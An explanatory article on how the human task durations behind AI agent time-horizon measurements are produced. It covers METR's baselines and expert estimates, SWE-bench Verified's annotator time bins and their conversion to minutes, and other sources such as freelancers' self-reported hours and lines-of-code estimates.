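# Estimated Rather Than Measured Durations for Long Software and Research Tasks

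## What is a task's duration, and why is it sometimes estimated?

Researchers who test AI agents, which are AI models that work through a job in many steps with tools such as a command line, often report results in terms of how long the tasks take people. For example, they might say that an agent can do software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. This unit is easy to understand and puts models from 2019 and 2026 on the same scale. But it requires a duration for every task in the test, and many of those durations are estimated rather than measured.

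METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tests agents on a suite of software and research tasks. In one task, the agent must write custom code for a graphics processor to speed up a Python tool that replays trades against past market data. It has to aim for a thirtyfold speed-up and keep everything the tool could do before. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists this task at eight hours. One can measure a task's duration by paying several competent programmers to do it and timing them, or estimate it by asking someone who knows the work how long it would take. Durations are sometimes estimated mainly because asking is cheaper than timing, especially when the task takes a day or more.

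A task's duration, whether measured or estimated, is the working time a specified kind of person needs to complete it successfully. Working time leaves out nights and weekends, so Kwa and colleagues count a month as about 167 hours. The task also has to be one piece of work. METR's page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

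### Who does the work, with what, and how well

A task's duration has a definite meaning only if it specifies what kind of person does the task. Kwa and colleagues saw this with a few real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. A maintainer of the repository took 5 minutes to fix a plotting step that had stopped with a file-not-found error. An outside contractor with the relevant professional skills took 81 minutes, and both solutions were good enough to merge unchanged. Another issue, adding simple comments across ten Python files, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. On the issues that both groups tried, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

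The difference is mostly context, which Kwa and colleagues define as information that experienced employees use for a task but that is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts. The maintainer knows where the bug is likely to be and which past bugs it resembles, while the contractor is still learning what the project's tools do. Both 5 minutes and 81 minutes are valid durations for the plotting repair, the first for a maintainer and the second for a contractor. METR's figures are durations for people like the contractor. The baseliners, as METR calls the people who make timed attempts, have about five years of relevant experience on average but no history with the project, and METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. There is some evidence that contractors' times are also the better measure for AI agents. On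 the repository issues, the agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times and lower than would be predicted from the maintainers' times, but the evidence is weak because there were so few issues.

A task's duration also depends on the tools people use, especially AI tools. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave every participant the same job, which was to cut the running time of a script that fine-tunes a language model. Each participant was randomly assigned one of two AI models, Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, and had eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that participants with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. A duration based on people who may use AI therefore goes out of date as the AI improves.

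METR's own suite has different rules on whether baseliners could use AI tools. Most of its longer tasks come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, for which METR discarded attempts where the baseliner had used forbidden AI tools. A handful come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems whose baseliners were free to use AI tools. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a similar analysis built on a machine-learning benchmark, specifies a median AI researcher with no AI assistance. An "eight-hour task" therefore means something slightly different in each of the three.

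A task's duration also depends on the standard of success. In the repository experiment, a contractor spent 113 minutes on an issue that a maintainer had closed in 20. The maintainers who graded the contractor's work gave it 0.25 out of 1, the score for work that needs changes before it can be merged. Recording 113 minutes as the contractor's duration for the task would be a mistake, because the contractor had not finished it to the standard the maintainer met.

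The point at which timing starts can affect a task's measured duration, mainly for short tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 timed attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead makes little difference on an eight-hour task. For tasks of a few seconds, METR built a separate web application that starts the timer only after the general instructions.

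### From several attempts to one number

To measure a task's duration, METR hires people, called baseliners, to do the task in the same computer environment as the agents. It records their screens and sound so that reviewers can catch cheating, and it pays bonuses for success and for finishing faster than other baseliners. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-examination of METR's data, reports that a task typically gets about four timed attempts, or baselines. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's duration.

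Suppose three people finish a task in one, three and nine hours. The arithmetic mean is 13/3, or about 4.3 hours. For the geometric mean one multiplies the times and takes the cube root:

(1 × 3 × 9)^(1/3) = 27^(1/3) = 3 hours.

The geometric mean is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the times and converting back to hours, so it depends on the ratios between times rather than their differences. If three people take one, three and nine hours, the fastest and slowest cancel out exactly, and the geometric mean is three hours. If the slowest person had taken eighteen hours instead of nine, the arithmetic mean would have risen from 4.3 to 7.3 hours, and the geometric mean only from 3 to about 3.8. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because different people's times on one task are roughly log-normal (their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve), and because it predicts the success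 of AI models better than the arithmetic mean does.

The measured duration leaves out failed attempts. If a fourth person had given up after ten hours, the duration would still be three hours, although that person evidently needed more than ten. Kwa and colleagues exclude failures partly because working out how the chance of success grows with time would take many more attempts. They also argue that many of the failures had causes with no counterpart in a machine, such as a baseliner lacking the expertise, getting bored, or moving on because the payment scheme made it profitable to abandon a hard task early. They concede that counting only successes lowers the durations, especially for longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. A measured duration therefore also depends on a judgement about which attempts to count.

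### How the duration enters a time horizon

The durations serve as the scale on which METR places AI models. It lets an agent attempt each task several times, about eight in the 2025 paper, and marks every run as a success or a failure. It then fits a curve to the results:

p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p(success) is the probability that the agent completes the task, and t is the task's duration. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability and equals one half at x = 0. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the task duration at which the two logarithms cancel and the curve gives the agent an even chance of success. The slope β determines how steeply p(success) falls as tasks get longer. Each agent has its own h and β, fitted to its record of successes and failures.

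For example, Kwa and colleagues report a horizon, h, of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's model o3. Let β be 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. This illustrative value puts the duration at which the model succeeds 80% of the time at about a fifth of h, which is consistent with the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found. One of the shorter tasks in the suite, which involves a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, has a duration, t, of nine minutes. Then log h − log t is about 3.61, multiplying by 0.6 gives 2.17, and the predicted probability of success is about 0.90. For the eight-hour task with the trading tool, t is 480 minutes, the difference is about −2.13, multiplying by 0.6 gives −1.28, and the predicted probability is about 0.22.

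Both calculations used a single number, t, for the task's duration. In the earlier example, three people took one, three and nine hours, which made t equal to 3. It would also be 3 if each person had taken exactly three hours, or if no baseliner had tried the task and an expert had estimated three hours. The curve is the same in all three cases. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) states that every task has one length, based on either observed human times or an estimate, and that both kinds go into the same model.

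METR's usual error bars don't make up for this either. To compute them, Kwa and colleagues resample the families of related tasks, then the tasks, then the agent's runs, but keep the human times fixed. A separate check in the same paper does add random noise to the durations. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) objects that the analysis treats human time as "a precisely known quantity", and finds that the intervals around the horizons widen by 14% when they include the uncertainty in human time.

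### Measured, estimated, or fixed by design

In METR's suite, t is a geometric mean or an estimate of one for every task except those in RE-Bench, where METR set it at eight hours. RE-Bench problems are open-ended. For example, however fast a baseliner makes a piece of graphics-processor code, somebody could make it a little faster. METR therefore gave people eight hours to get the best score they could, and set the threshold for success at the average score of the human runs that lasted between seven and nine hours. HCAST tasks, by contrast, have a required score set in advance, and METR measures how long people take to reach it. The eight hours are really a time budget, which fits the definition of task duration a little awkwardly. Unless all the baseliners scored the same, some of those whose runs went into the average must have scored below it, and so failed the task by that threshold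 after working for roughly its official duration.

METR estimates a task's duration when it has no usable times, because nobody succeeded, too few people did, or the attempts broke the rules. Kwa and colleagues explain that METR's researchers base these estimates on the durations of similar tasks with successful baselines and on the length of QA runs, which are trials to check that a task works. For the 2025 suite, METR made sure that at least one person had completed every task, but many of these people were its own staff or worked under other conditions, so their times did not count as baselines. An estimate in this suite may well rely on the time of one real person, though not the kind of person the definition specifies. An employee who knows how METR builds its tasks could easily be faster than a contractor seeing one for the first time. Other groups estimate durations without any such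 trial. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, annotators sorted issues into a few time ranges, and for WeirdML a language model estimated the hours.

In METR's first time-horizon suite, TH1 of March 2025, Kwa and colleagues report human baselines for 148 of 169 tasks and researchers' estimates for the other 21, or 12%. (Elsewhere in the paper they count 170 tasks.) The enlarged suite of January 2026, TH1.1, has 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of them, or about 66, an expert's value replaces human times that METR could not obtain or judged invalid. This agrees with the count in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), an economic model of AI research that draws on the same data. Tadepalli uses 96 tasks whose lengths come from timed attempts, including the RE-Bench tasks. METR's employees timed another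 66 tasks that take less than a minute, which leaves 66 of the 228.

Those very short tasks lower the overall share of estimated durations, but they have little bearing on a model whose horizon runs to hours. Each is a single step, such as picking out which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and takes almost no effort to time. Without them, the estimated share is 21 of 103 tasks (20%) in TH1 and 66 of 162 (41%) in TH1.1.

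Estimates are even more common for the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for such tasks are more often "guesstimated" than measured.

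## How did SWE-bench Verified issues get their time bins?

Every duration in SWE-bench Verified is an estimate. The benchmark consists of 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Programmers have already resolved all of them. An AI agent gets the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, or set of changes to the code. It succeeds if the patched code passes a set of tests, including the new ones that came with the original fix.

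In 2024, OpenAI selected the 500 issues from SWE-bench, an older and larger benchmark, because some of SWE-bench's tasks were close to impossible. One example in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) is an issue from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. To pass the tests, an agent had to produce a warning with the exact wording the programmers had settled on in a discussion the agent could not see. OpenAI brought in software developers to read the issues and flag such cases, and asked them on the same form how long each fix would take.

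### What the annotators had in front of them

The annotators were 93 developers with experience in Python. Before starting, each had to pass a test based on 50 issues that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Annotators did not need to know the projects beforehand, but they had time to get familiar with each one. OpenAI drew 1,699 issues at random from SWE-bench, and three annotators labelled each issue separately, producing 5,097 completed forms.

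Under OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, annotators first opened the pull request, the page where a programmer had submitted the original repair, and looked over the relevant code. They then read the text of the issue, without following its links or reading the discussion below it, and rated from 0 to 3 how clearly it specified the problem. Next they studied the original repair, which OpenAI calls the gold patch, and its tests, and rated whether the tests would accept every reasonable solution. Only after these ratings, they answered the question about time by picking one of four bins and explaining their choice in writing. At the end of the form, they rated their overall confidence from 1 to 5.

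The annotators had already read the solution when they estimated how long it would take to find. A three-line fix may have taken someone an afternoon of searching, which is not apparent from the fix itself. But it is hard to see what else OpenAI could have done at this scale. Annotators who had not seen the solution would often have had to work it out before estimating, and OpenAI might as well have timed them doing so.

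Labelling was slow even though the annotators had the solution. In *SPICE*, a paper about automating this kind of labelling, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) estimate that OpenAI's annotation took about 2,265 hours, or roughly 27 minutes per form for all the questions together. The same team labelled 840 issues from another collection using two of OpenAI's questions, and needed 20 to 40 minutes per issue, plus up to two hours when an annotator switched to a new project. Judging an issue therefore took about as long as the annotators thought a typical repair would take.

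### The question and its four answers

Annotators estimated how long an experienced software engineer would need to understand the problem in the issue, arrive at a solution and write the code. They assumed that the engineer had already had a few hours to get to know the codebase. If the issue was too vague to solve, they could assume that somebody had clarified what the solution should achieve, but the engineer still had to work out how to achieve it. The table gives the four possible answers, OpenAI's example for each, and the number of issues assigned to each.

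| Bin | Example in the instructions | Issues in SWE-bench Verified | Share of SWE-bench Verified | Share of all 1,699 annotated issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | A trivial change, such as adding assertions to a function | 194 | 38.8% | 24.5% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | A small change that takes some thought | 261 | 52.2% | 53.3% |
| 1 to 4 hours | Rewriting much of a function, or editing several files | 42 | 8.4% | 19.4% |
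| Over 4 hours | A very obscure issue that needs a lot of research, with over 100 lines changed | 3 | 0.6% | 2.8% |

The question's wording excludes the few hours the engineer spends getting to know the code. For nine issues in ten, those hours are longer than the estimated repair. An outsider timed from first opening the project would have to spend at least some of them during the task. The engineer in the question therefore falls somewhere between METR's maintainers and its contractors. A bin of "15 minutes to 1 hour" can be right for this engineer but much too low for a contractor.

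The question also covers only the code for the solution. It does not mention writing tests, waiting for a reviewer or making requested changes. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), a later benchmark of JavaScript issues with images, reuses the question and explicitly tells annotators to ignore the time for writing tests. The estimate also assumes that the engineer succeeds. OpenAI notes this and expects that a typical engineer would fail to solve some of the issues. METR's measured durations have the same restriction.

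### From three labels to one

For the two questions about quality, OpenAI used the most severe of the three annotators' ratings, so it excluded an issue if even one annotator found the tests seriously unfair. Neither the announcement nor the instructions give a rule for combining the three time estimates.

The rule for combining annotators' estimates could matter a good deal. Suppose an issue belongs in the bin from 15 minutes to an hour, and each of three annotators independently has a 10% chance of putting it in a longer one. If the longest estimate is used, the chance that the issue ends up too high is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If two of the three have to agree, the chance is about 3%. *SWE-bench Multimodal* used the label that most annotators chose or, when all three differed, the middle one.

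There is no published figure for how well OpenAI's annotators agreed about time. Oliva and colleagues used the annotations that OpenAI released to calculate agreement on the quality questions, but they skipped the time estimates, which had played no part in deciding which issues were sound. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and they treat about 0.67 as the minimum for usable labels. Alpha was 0.41 for the tests and 0.24 for the clarity of the issue (0.21 elsewhere in the paper). These values are low even though annotators counted as agreeing whenever they fell on the same side of the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

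The closest substitute comes from *SWE-bench Multimodal*, where three annotators put each of 100 issues into the same four bins. Their Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure, was 0.78, which is high. Agreement would probably be lower among 93 developers hired for the job, because these three annotators helped write the paper. High agreement also would not make the estimates accurate. The annotators said the size of the gold patch was one of their strongest cues, and people who rely on the same cue will agree even where it misleads them.

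### Few long issues, and a filter that removed most of them

About 39% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified are estimated to take less than 15 minutes, and 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. Only three have an estimate above four hours. If a long task is one that takes at least eight working hours, the benchmark contains at most three, and the labels don't show whether it contains any.

Sources differ slightly on how many issues are in the easiest bin. In its announcement, OpenAI counted 196 issues under 15 minutes and 45 over an hour, which leaves 259 in between. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from a company that tests AI models, lists 194, 261, 42 and 3 for the four bins, and the percentages in *SWE-bench Multimodal* match those counts. Both versions have 45 issues over an hour, so they differ only on two issues near the 15-minute line. Both counts for the easiest bin round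 to 39%, and the difference doesn't affect any result discussed here.

Long issues are scarce in SWE-bench Verified partly because of the screening. Developers annotated 1,699 issues and estimated that about 377 of them would take more than an hour. Only 45 of these, about one in eight, made it into the final 500, compared with 455 of the roughly 1,322 shorter issues, or about one in three. OpenAI included as many of the long issues as it could and filled the remaining places at random, so the long issues must have failed the quality checks far more often. Presumably, when an issue requires a bigger change, its description is more likely to leave something out, and its tests are more likely to reject a good solution over a detail.

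*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, adds that SWE-bench already favoured small, isolated bugs, because it admits only repairs that a project accepted and that also changed its tests. The few long issues left in the benchmark passed both filters, so they are probably tidier than most work that takes a programmer half a day.

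### Turning bins into minutes

To calculate a time horizon one needs a number for each task, and a bin is a range. METR therefore gave every issue in a bin the geometric mean of the bin's two edges. For the two middle bins this is simple:

√(15 × 60) = 30 minutes

√(60 × 240) = 120 minutes

Thirty minutes is twice the lower edge of the 15-minute to 1-hour bin and half the upper edge. Arithmetic means would have given 37.5 minutes for that bin and 150 minutes for the 1-to-4-hour bin, each a quarter more than the value used.

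The shortest and longest bins each lack a limit, so someone has to assume one. For the longest bin, METR chose an upper limit of 16 hours, which gives an estimate of √(4 × 16) = 8 hours. A limit of 40 hours would have given 12.6 hours. The choice affects only three issues, and METR found that they made no meaningful difference to its results.

The bottom bin is a bigger problem. Its lower edge cannot be zero, because the geometric mean would then be zero too. METR used 3.9 minutes for this bin, which corresponds to a lower edge of one minute. A lower edge of half a minute would have given 2.7 minutes, and five minutes would have given 8.7. There is no basis in the annotations for choosing among these, since the annotators said only "less than 15 minutes". Yet the choice sets the duration of 194 issues and shifts them relative to the other 306. That changes the horizons of weak models more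 than those of strong ones, which in turn changes the calculated doubling time.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 office and desktop tasks, uses a somewhat different conversion. Two annotators each gave a time range for every task, such as 10 to 30 minutes. The researchers took the midpoint of each range and, where the two differed, used the geometric mean of the midpoints. A disputed task therefore gets a value between the two answers, whereas a majority rule would discard the dissenting estimate. Many of the tasks still share the same duration.

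Having only four values discards a lot of information. In the bin from 15 minutes to an hour, a 16-minute repair and a 59-minute repair both count as 30 minutes. Even when the bin is correct, that figure can be off by up to a factor of two in either direction, and the average error is a factor of about 1.4 if the true durations are spread evenly over the bin on a logarithmic scale. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for inferring human times from AI models' results, finds that the time horizon of the best models doubles about every six months. At that rate, the horizon takes about a year to cross a bin this wide, and meanwhile the labels cannot show whether models are solving longer issues or just more of the short ones.

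Since 455 of the 500 issues have a duration of either 3.9 or 30 minutes, a curve fitted to the results depends mostly on the success rates at those two durations. If the curve gives a model a horizon of 11 minutes, that figure comes from the curve's assumed shape between the two points, because no issue has a duration near 11 minutes.

*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers several programming languages, sorts its issues into the same four time ranges but treats everything from an hour upwards as "hard", so a 70-minute repair and a week-long one belong to the same level. In *DARE*, Lee, Jung and Nam (2026) keep difficulty continuous, arguing that grouping a continuous quantity loses information and statistical power. They define an issue's difficulty as the share of AI agents that fail on it. This gives many more than four levels for SWE-bench Verified, where 125 agent configurations have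 tried all 500 issues, but it doesn't measure how long a repair takes.

### What the amount of code can confirm

Brand and Denain compared the bins with the number of lines that the gold patch changed. The average rises from bin to bin, and they conclude that the time estimates correlate well with the amount of code. The table below shows these averages beside the minutes derived from the bins, using one minute and 16 hours as the outer edges. There is no average for the last bin, which has only three issues.

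| Bin | Geometric midpoint | Ordinary midpoint | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 8 minutes | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 30 minutes | 37.5 minutes | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 2 hours | 2.5 hours | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 8 hours | 10 hours | – |

This is some evidence that the annotators put the issues in a sensible order, but it is weaker than it looks, because some of the correlation would exist even if size were a poor guide to time. The annotators could see the patch, and the instructions mention edits to several files and changes of more than 100 lines as signs of a long task. The labels in *SWE-bench Multimodal* follow size very closely. In the shortest bin, 12 of the 13 patches changed ten lines or fewer, while all six in the longest changed at least 186. The annotators did use some judgement, though. The one large patch in the shortest bin changed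 163 lines, nearly all of them in an automatically generated file. They also noticed that a small edit can take a long time if finding the right place requires a lot of context.

The success rates of AI models are a better check on the order of the bins, because the models never see the gold patch or the labels during the test. Vals AI breaks down the results of 88 models by bin. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, solved 84% of the issues under 15 minutes, 65% of those between 15 minutes and an hour, and 26% of those between one and four hours. The rates fall across the first three bins for all but a few of the strongest models, which solve nearly all the issues. Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated, with a top score of 97%, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels it "Flawed".

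Patch sizes and success rates cannot confirm how many minutes the repairs take. All the evidence described so far would be the same even if every repair really took three times as long as the annotators thought. The issues would still be in the same order, with the same number of changed lines in each bin, and the models would still solve the same ones.

Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence on the minutes. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solve it, then used METR's tasks with known durations to convert difficulty into time. For SWE-bench Verified, the median inferred time rose from one bin to the next and roughly matched the bins' ranges. But the method assumes that a given difficulty for AI models means the same human time in both sets of tasks. This may not hold, because the 12 projects are popular, and Brand and Denain think models probably saw the code,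 and even some of the issues, in training. If so, the issues would be easier for models than their length warrants, and the inferred times would be too short.

The line counts suggest that the shortest bin, or at least the time METR assigned to it, is wrong. An engineer who changes 5 lines in 3.9 minutes is changing about 1.3 lines per minute, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 in the next two bins. One would expect the shortest bin to have the lowest rate, because reading the issue and finding the right file take up a larger share of a small repair. At the pace of the longer bins, five lines would take 11 or 12 minutes. This comparison is rough because lines of code vary so much, but the few attempts at such issues that METR has timed also suggest that the estimate is too low.

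## How else do researchers put hours or weeks on work nobody has timed?

Difficulty bins are tolerable for SWE-bench Verified because most of its issues probably take less than an hour. But a label such as "over 4 hours" is nearly useless for a task that takes several days. To estimate the length of such a task, researchers compare it with a similar one that somebody has timed, ask the person who did the work, count the lines of the finished program, or ask a language model.

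### Comparing with a task that people have finished

METR usually estimates a task's duration after trying and failing to measure it. Kwa and colleagues used 558 timed attempts at tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench, of which 286 succeeded. Where nobody succeeded, METR's researchers estimated the duration from QA runs and similar timed tasks. On its page of current figures, METR describes a slightly different practice, in which it can use an expert's estimate or the time from a QA run directly as the task's duration. The choice between these can change the result a lot.

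One of the tasks that Kwa and colleagues list takes 56 minutes. The baseliner writes a Python script that converts data from one format to another, and has to work out the conversion rules from example files. Suppose METR adds a harder version with more rules, and no baseliner completes it. An employee who tries both versions as QA runs needs 20 minutes for the original and 50 for the harder one. (Apart from the 56 minutes, these numbers are invented.) The harder version took the employee 2.5 times as long, so an estimate for an outside contractor would be

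56 × (50 / 20) = 140 minutes.

This assumes that the employee's speed advantage is the same on both versions. The employee did the original 2.8 times as fast as the contractors, and the calculation applies the same ratio to the harder version. A researcher may well make the comparison by eye, but it still relies on this assumption.

If no similar task had been timed, the researcher would have only the 50 minutes from the QA run, which would be too low for a contractor. On METR's own repository, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Scaling the 50 minutes by that gap would give about 4 to 15 hours, which is probably too high, because the maintainers knew that repository unusually well. The same QA run can therefore support an estimate of 50 minutes, 140 minutes or 15 hours, depending on what the researcher compares it with.

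Tasks that no baseliner could finish are the ones that most need a good comparison and the hardest to find one for, because every task with a successful baseline is one that somebody could finish. An unfinished task may contain an obstacle that the most similar timed task lacks, in which case the estimate will be too low. A researcher who knows that everyone failed may also overcompensate and estimate too high. If several estimates depend on the same timed task, an error in its duration affects all of them and won't cancel out.

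When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1, it dropped 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the human time of 26 of the remaining 155. It also redefined half of those 26 tasks. The revisions don't show how far off the old estimates were, partly because METR also calls measured durations "estimates", so some of the changes may come from new timings.

The same update made the comparisons harder for long tasks. The number of long tasks with estimated durations rose from 8 to 26, while the number with measured times, which could serve as a reference, fell from 6 to 5.

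### Longer and more open-ended tasks in TH2

METR's November 2026 suite, TH2, extends the range further. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, cover difficulty estimation and baselining in one appendix, since the suite needs both. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes the new tasks as estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also says that METR scores each task's difficulty by how long human testers took to finish it, which is true only of tasks whose durations were measured rather than estimated.

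Researchers often have to estimate the length of such long tasks from a much shorter one. Suppose the nearest timed task takes ten hours and the new one looks ten times as big. If time grows in proportion to size, the estimate is 100 hours. If each doubling in size multiplies the time by 2.3 instead of 2, the estimate is about 160 hours, or nearly a working month. Timing the ten-hour task gives little evidence about which is right. Time may grow faster than size if each repair exposes another fault. But a long project also saves time relative to its size, because people set up their tools once and get quicker as they learn the code.

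The update also includes more open-ended tasks, which have no obvious finishing point. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. How long this would take a person depends on how good the design has to be. Somebody could write a poor one in an afternoon, but a useful one might take weeks, so two estimators with different standards in mind could disagree by a factor of ten and both be right. METR avoided this problem in RE-Bench by fixing the time instead, but anyone who estimates the time has to decide first how good the work must be.

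### Asking the person who did the work

Researchers can ask people who have already done the work how long it took. OpenAI did this for *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations, and Mazeika and colleagues did it for *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a set of 240 paid freelance projects. The GDPval tasks took about seven hours on average, and a few took weeks. The freelancers' times for the Remote Labor Index projects have a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours.

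The median freelance project took 11.5 hours, so at least 120 of the 240 are long tasks, about four times as many as in TH1.1. The mean is 2.5 times the median because a minority of projects took much longer than the rest. If the times are roughly log-normal, about 18% of the projects took more than a 40-hour week. No organisation has timed people on nearly this many tasks of that length. The main advantage of asking people afterwards how long the work took is that the client has already paid for it.

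A reported time of this kind is more likely than a forecast to include unexpected delays. The person who did the job may well count an afternoon lost to a file that would not open, which someone estimating the job in advance, or from reading the solution, can overlook. The person also finished the work, so there is no need to assume that they would have succeeded.

But the person has no timed record of the work. A freelancer who made a short animation over two weeks, between other jobs, might say it took 12 hours or 20, depending on whether they count client calls, rendering time, and a round of changes after delivery. They will probably give a round number, and if they charged for ten hours, they may remember ten. A timed baseline has rules and a recording to settle such questions.

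Even if a freelancer remembers their hours perfectly, those hours show only how long one person took. Competent people differ a lot in speed, and the freelancer who won a project may be unusually fast at that kind of work. Freelancers may also have worked for the same client before and so had context that a newcomer would lack. That would make their hours more like those of METR's maintainers than those of its contractors.

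Researchers sometimes estimate durations from memories of similar tasks. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, Thomas Kwa needed durations for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. Kwa remembered that similar problems had taken about 8 minutes if easy, 20 if medium and 40 if hard when preparing for job interviews. Kwa then assumed that the real times in each group ranged from half to twice that figure.

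AI models' results raise a doubt about these figures. The models' success rate falls much more steeply from easy to hard LiveCodeBench problems than METR's suite would predict from the increase in duration. To match that prediction, hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long as easy ones, instead of five times. METR considers this unlikely and suspects that hard problems are also harder in ways that have little to do with length. That seems right, because a contest problem can depend on one insight that takes a minute to write down.

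### Working from the size of the finished program

A finished program has a length, which anyone can count. If one also knows how many lines a programmer writes in an hour, dividing the length by the pace gives a duration:

hours = lines of code / lines per hour

The length is exact, so all the uncertainty lies in the pace and in whether the job consists mainly of writing lines at all.

Estimates that a whole program would take weeks to write matter most for MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR. An AI model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Epoch AI explains that the new program's output must match the original's exactly, including on tests the model never sees. The 25 programs range from small Unix utilities to interpreters for programming languages. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) presents the benchmark as a way to find the largest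 software project that AI can complete on its own. Rein's *MirrorCode* (2026) describes the early results in terms of time rather than size, as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take weeks.

One such task is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines in the programming language Go. Epoch AI believes that rebuilding it would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. With 40-hour weeks, that is 80 to 680 hours, and one can work out the pace that each end of the range implies:

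16,000 / 80 = 200 lines per hour

16,000 / 680 ≈ 24 lines per hour

Writing 200 lines an hour for two weeks, with everything working at the end, would be very fast. The slower pace of 24 lines an hour is close to the average of 25 to 28 changed lines an hour implied by the two middle time bins of SWE-bench Verified. This is only weak support for the upper end of the range, because the bins are estimates too. Repairing someone else's code also takes more searching per line than writing new code, so a rebuild should go faster than 24 lines an hour. An estimate in the middle seems most plausible. The geometric mean of 2 and 17 weeks is about 5.8 weeks, and each end differs from it by a factor of nearly three.

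The original program's length may also be the wrong length to use. A person rebuilding gotree doesn't have to copy its structure and might write a shorter or longer program. For most programs on Epoch AI's leaderboard, models have to produce one version in Go and another in Ada, and the two may differ in length even though they must reproduce the same behaviour. Much of the work consists of running the original program with different inputs to find out what it does, which adds no lines of code. But the engineer doesn't have to make most of the decisions about what the program should do, which can take up much of the time when people write a program for the first time.

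METR has had discouraging results with other measures of size. Video-MME tests whether models can answer questions about videos, and METR used the length of the video as the human time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of the questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for a large increase in length. People can skip through a video to find the relevant part, so its length isn't a good guide to how long they take either. METR then tried a related benchmark, CG-Bench, whose creators had marked the segments needed to answer each question. The length of those segments also had little or no effect on how often the small model GPT-4o-mini answered correctly, across 3,000 questions.

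Job price predicted model success no better than video length did. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 did not correlate significantly with the price of the job. METR therefore warns against using the length of a video or the value of a job as a substitute for human time. Lines of code reflect work more directly than either, but researchers still need evidence that they track the hours worked.

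### How common timed people are across benchmarks

Kwa's comparison of domains shows how often researchers have to improvise. METR grades each benchmark's human data on three levels. The top grade means people attempted every task, the middle grade covers approximate annotations and times for a random sample, and the lowest means the durations are only estimates. The table sorts eleven benchmarks in a similar way, based on METR's description of where the times came from.

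| Benchmark | Type of task | Source of the human time |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded times** | | |
| METR's 2025 suite | Software and research | Baselines, with estimates for about 24 of 170 tasks |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | Length of demonstrations |
| WebArena | Using websites | Published records of attempts |
| **Annotations or a sample** | | |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing code | Annotators' time bins |
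| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | Mean of two experts' time annotations |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | Kwa's own times on 28 questions |
| **No timing of the tasks** | | |
| Mock AIME | Contest mathematics | The exam's time limit, divided among the questions |
| LiveCodeBench | Contest programming | Remembered times for similar problems |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |
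| Tesla FSD | Driving | Distance, at an assumed speed |
| RLBench | Controlling a robot | Length of demonstrations, taken as the human time |

Only three of the eleven benchmarks have recorded times for most or all of their durations, and five have no timings of people doing the tasks. The benchmarks with the best records have mostly short tasks, such as changing a setting on a desktop computer, which can be timed without hiring a specialist for a week. The figure of 24 estimated tasks in METR's suite is slightly higher than the 21 that Kwa and colleagues report.

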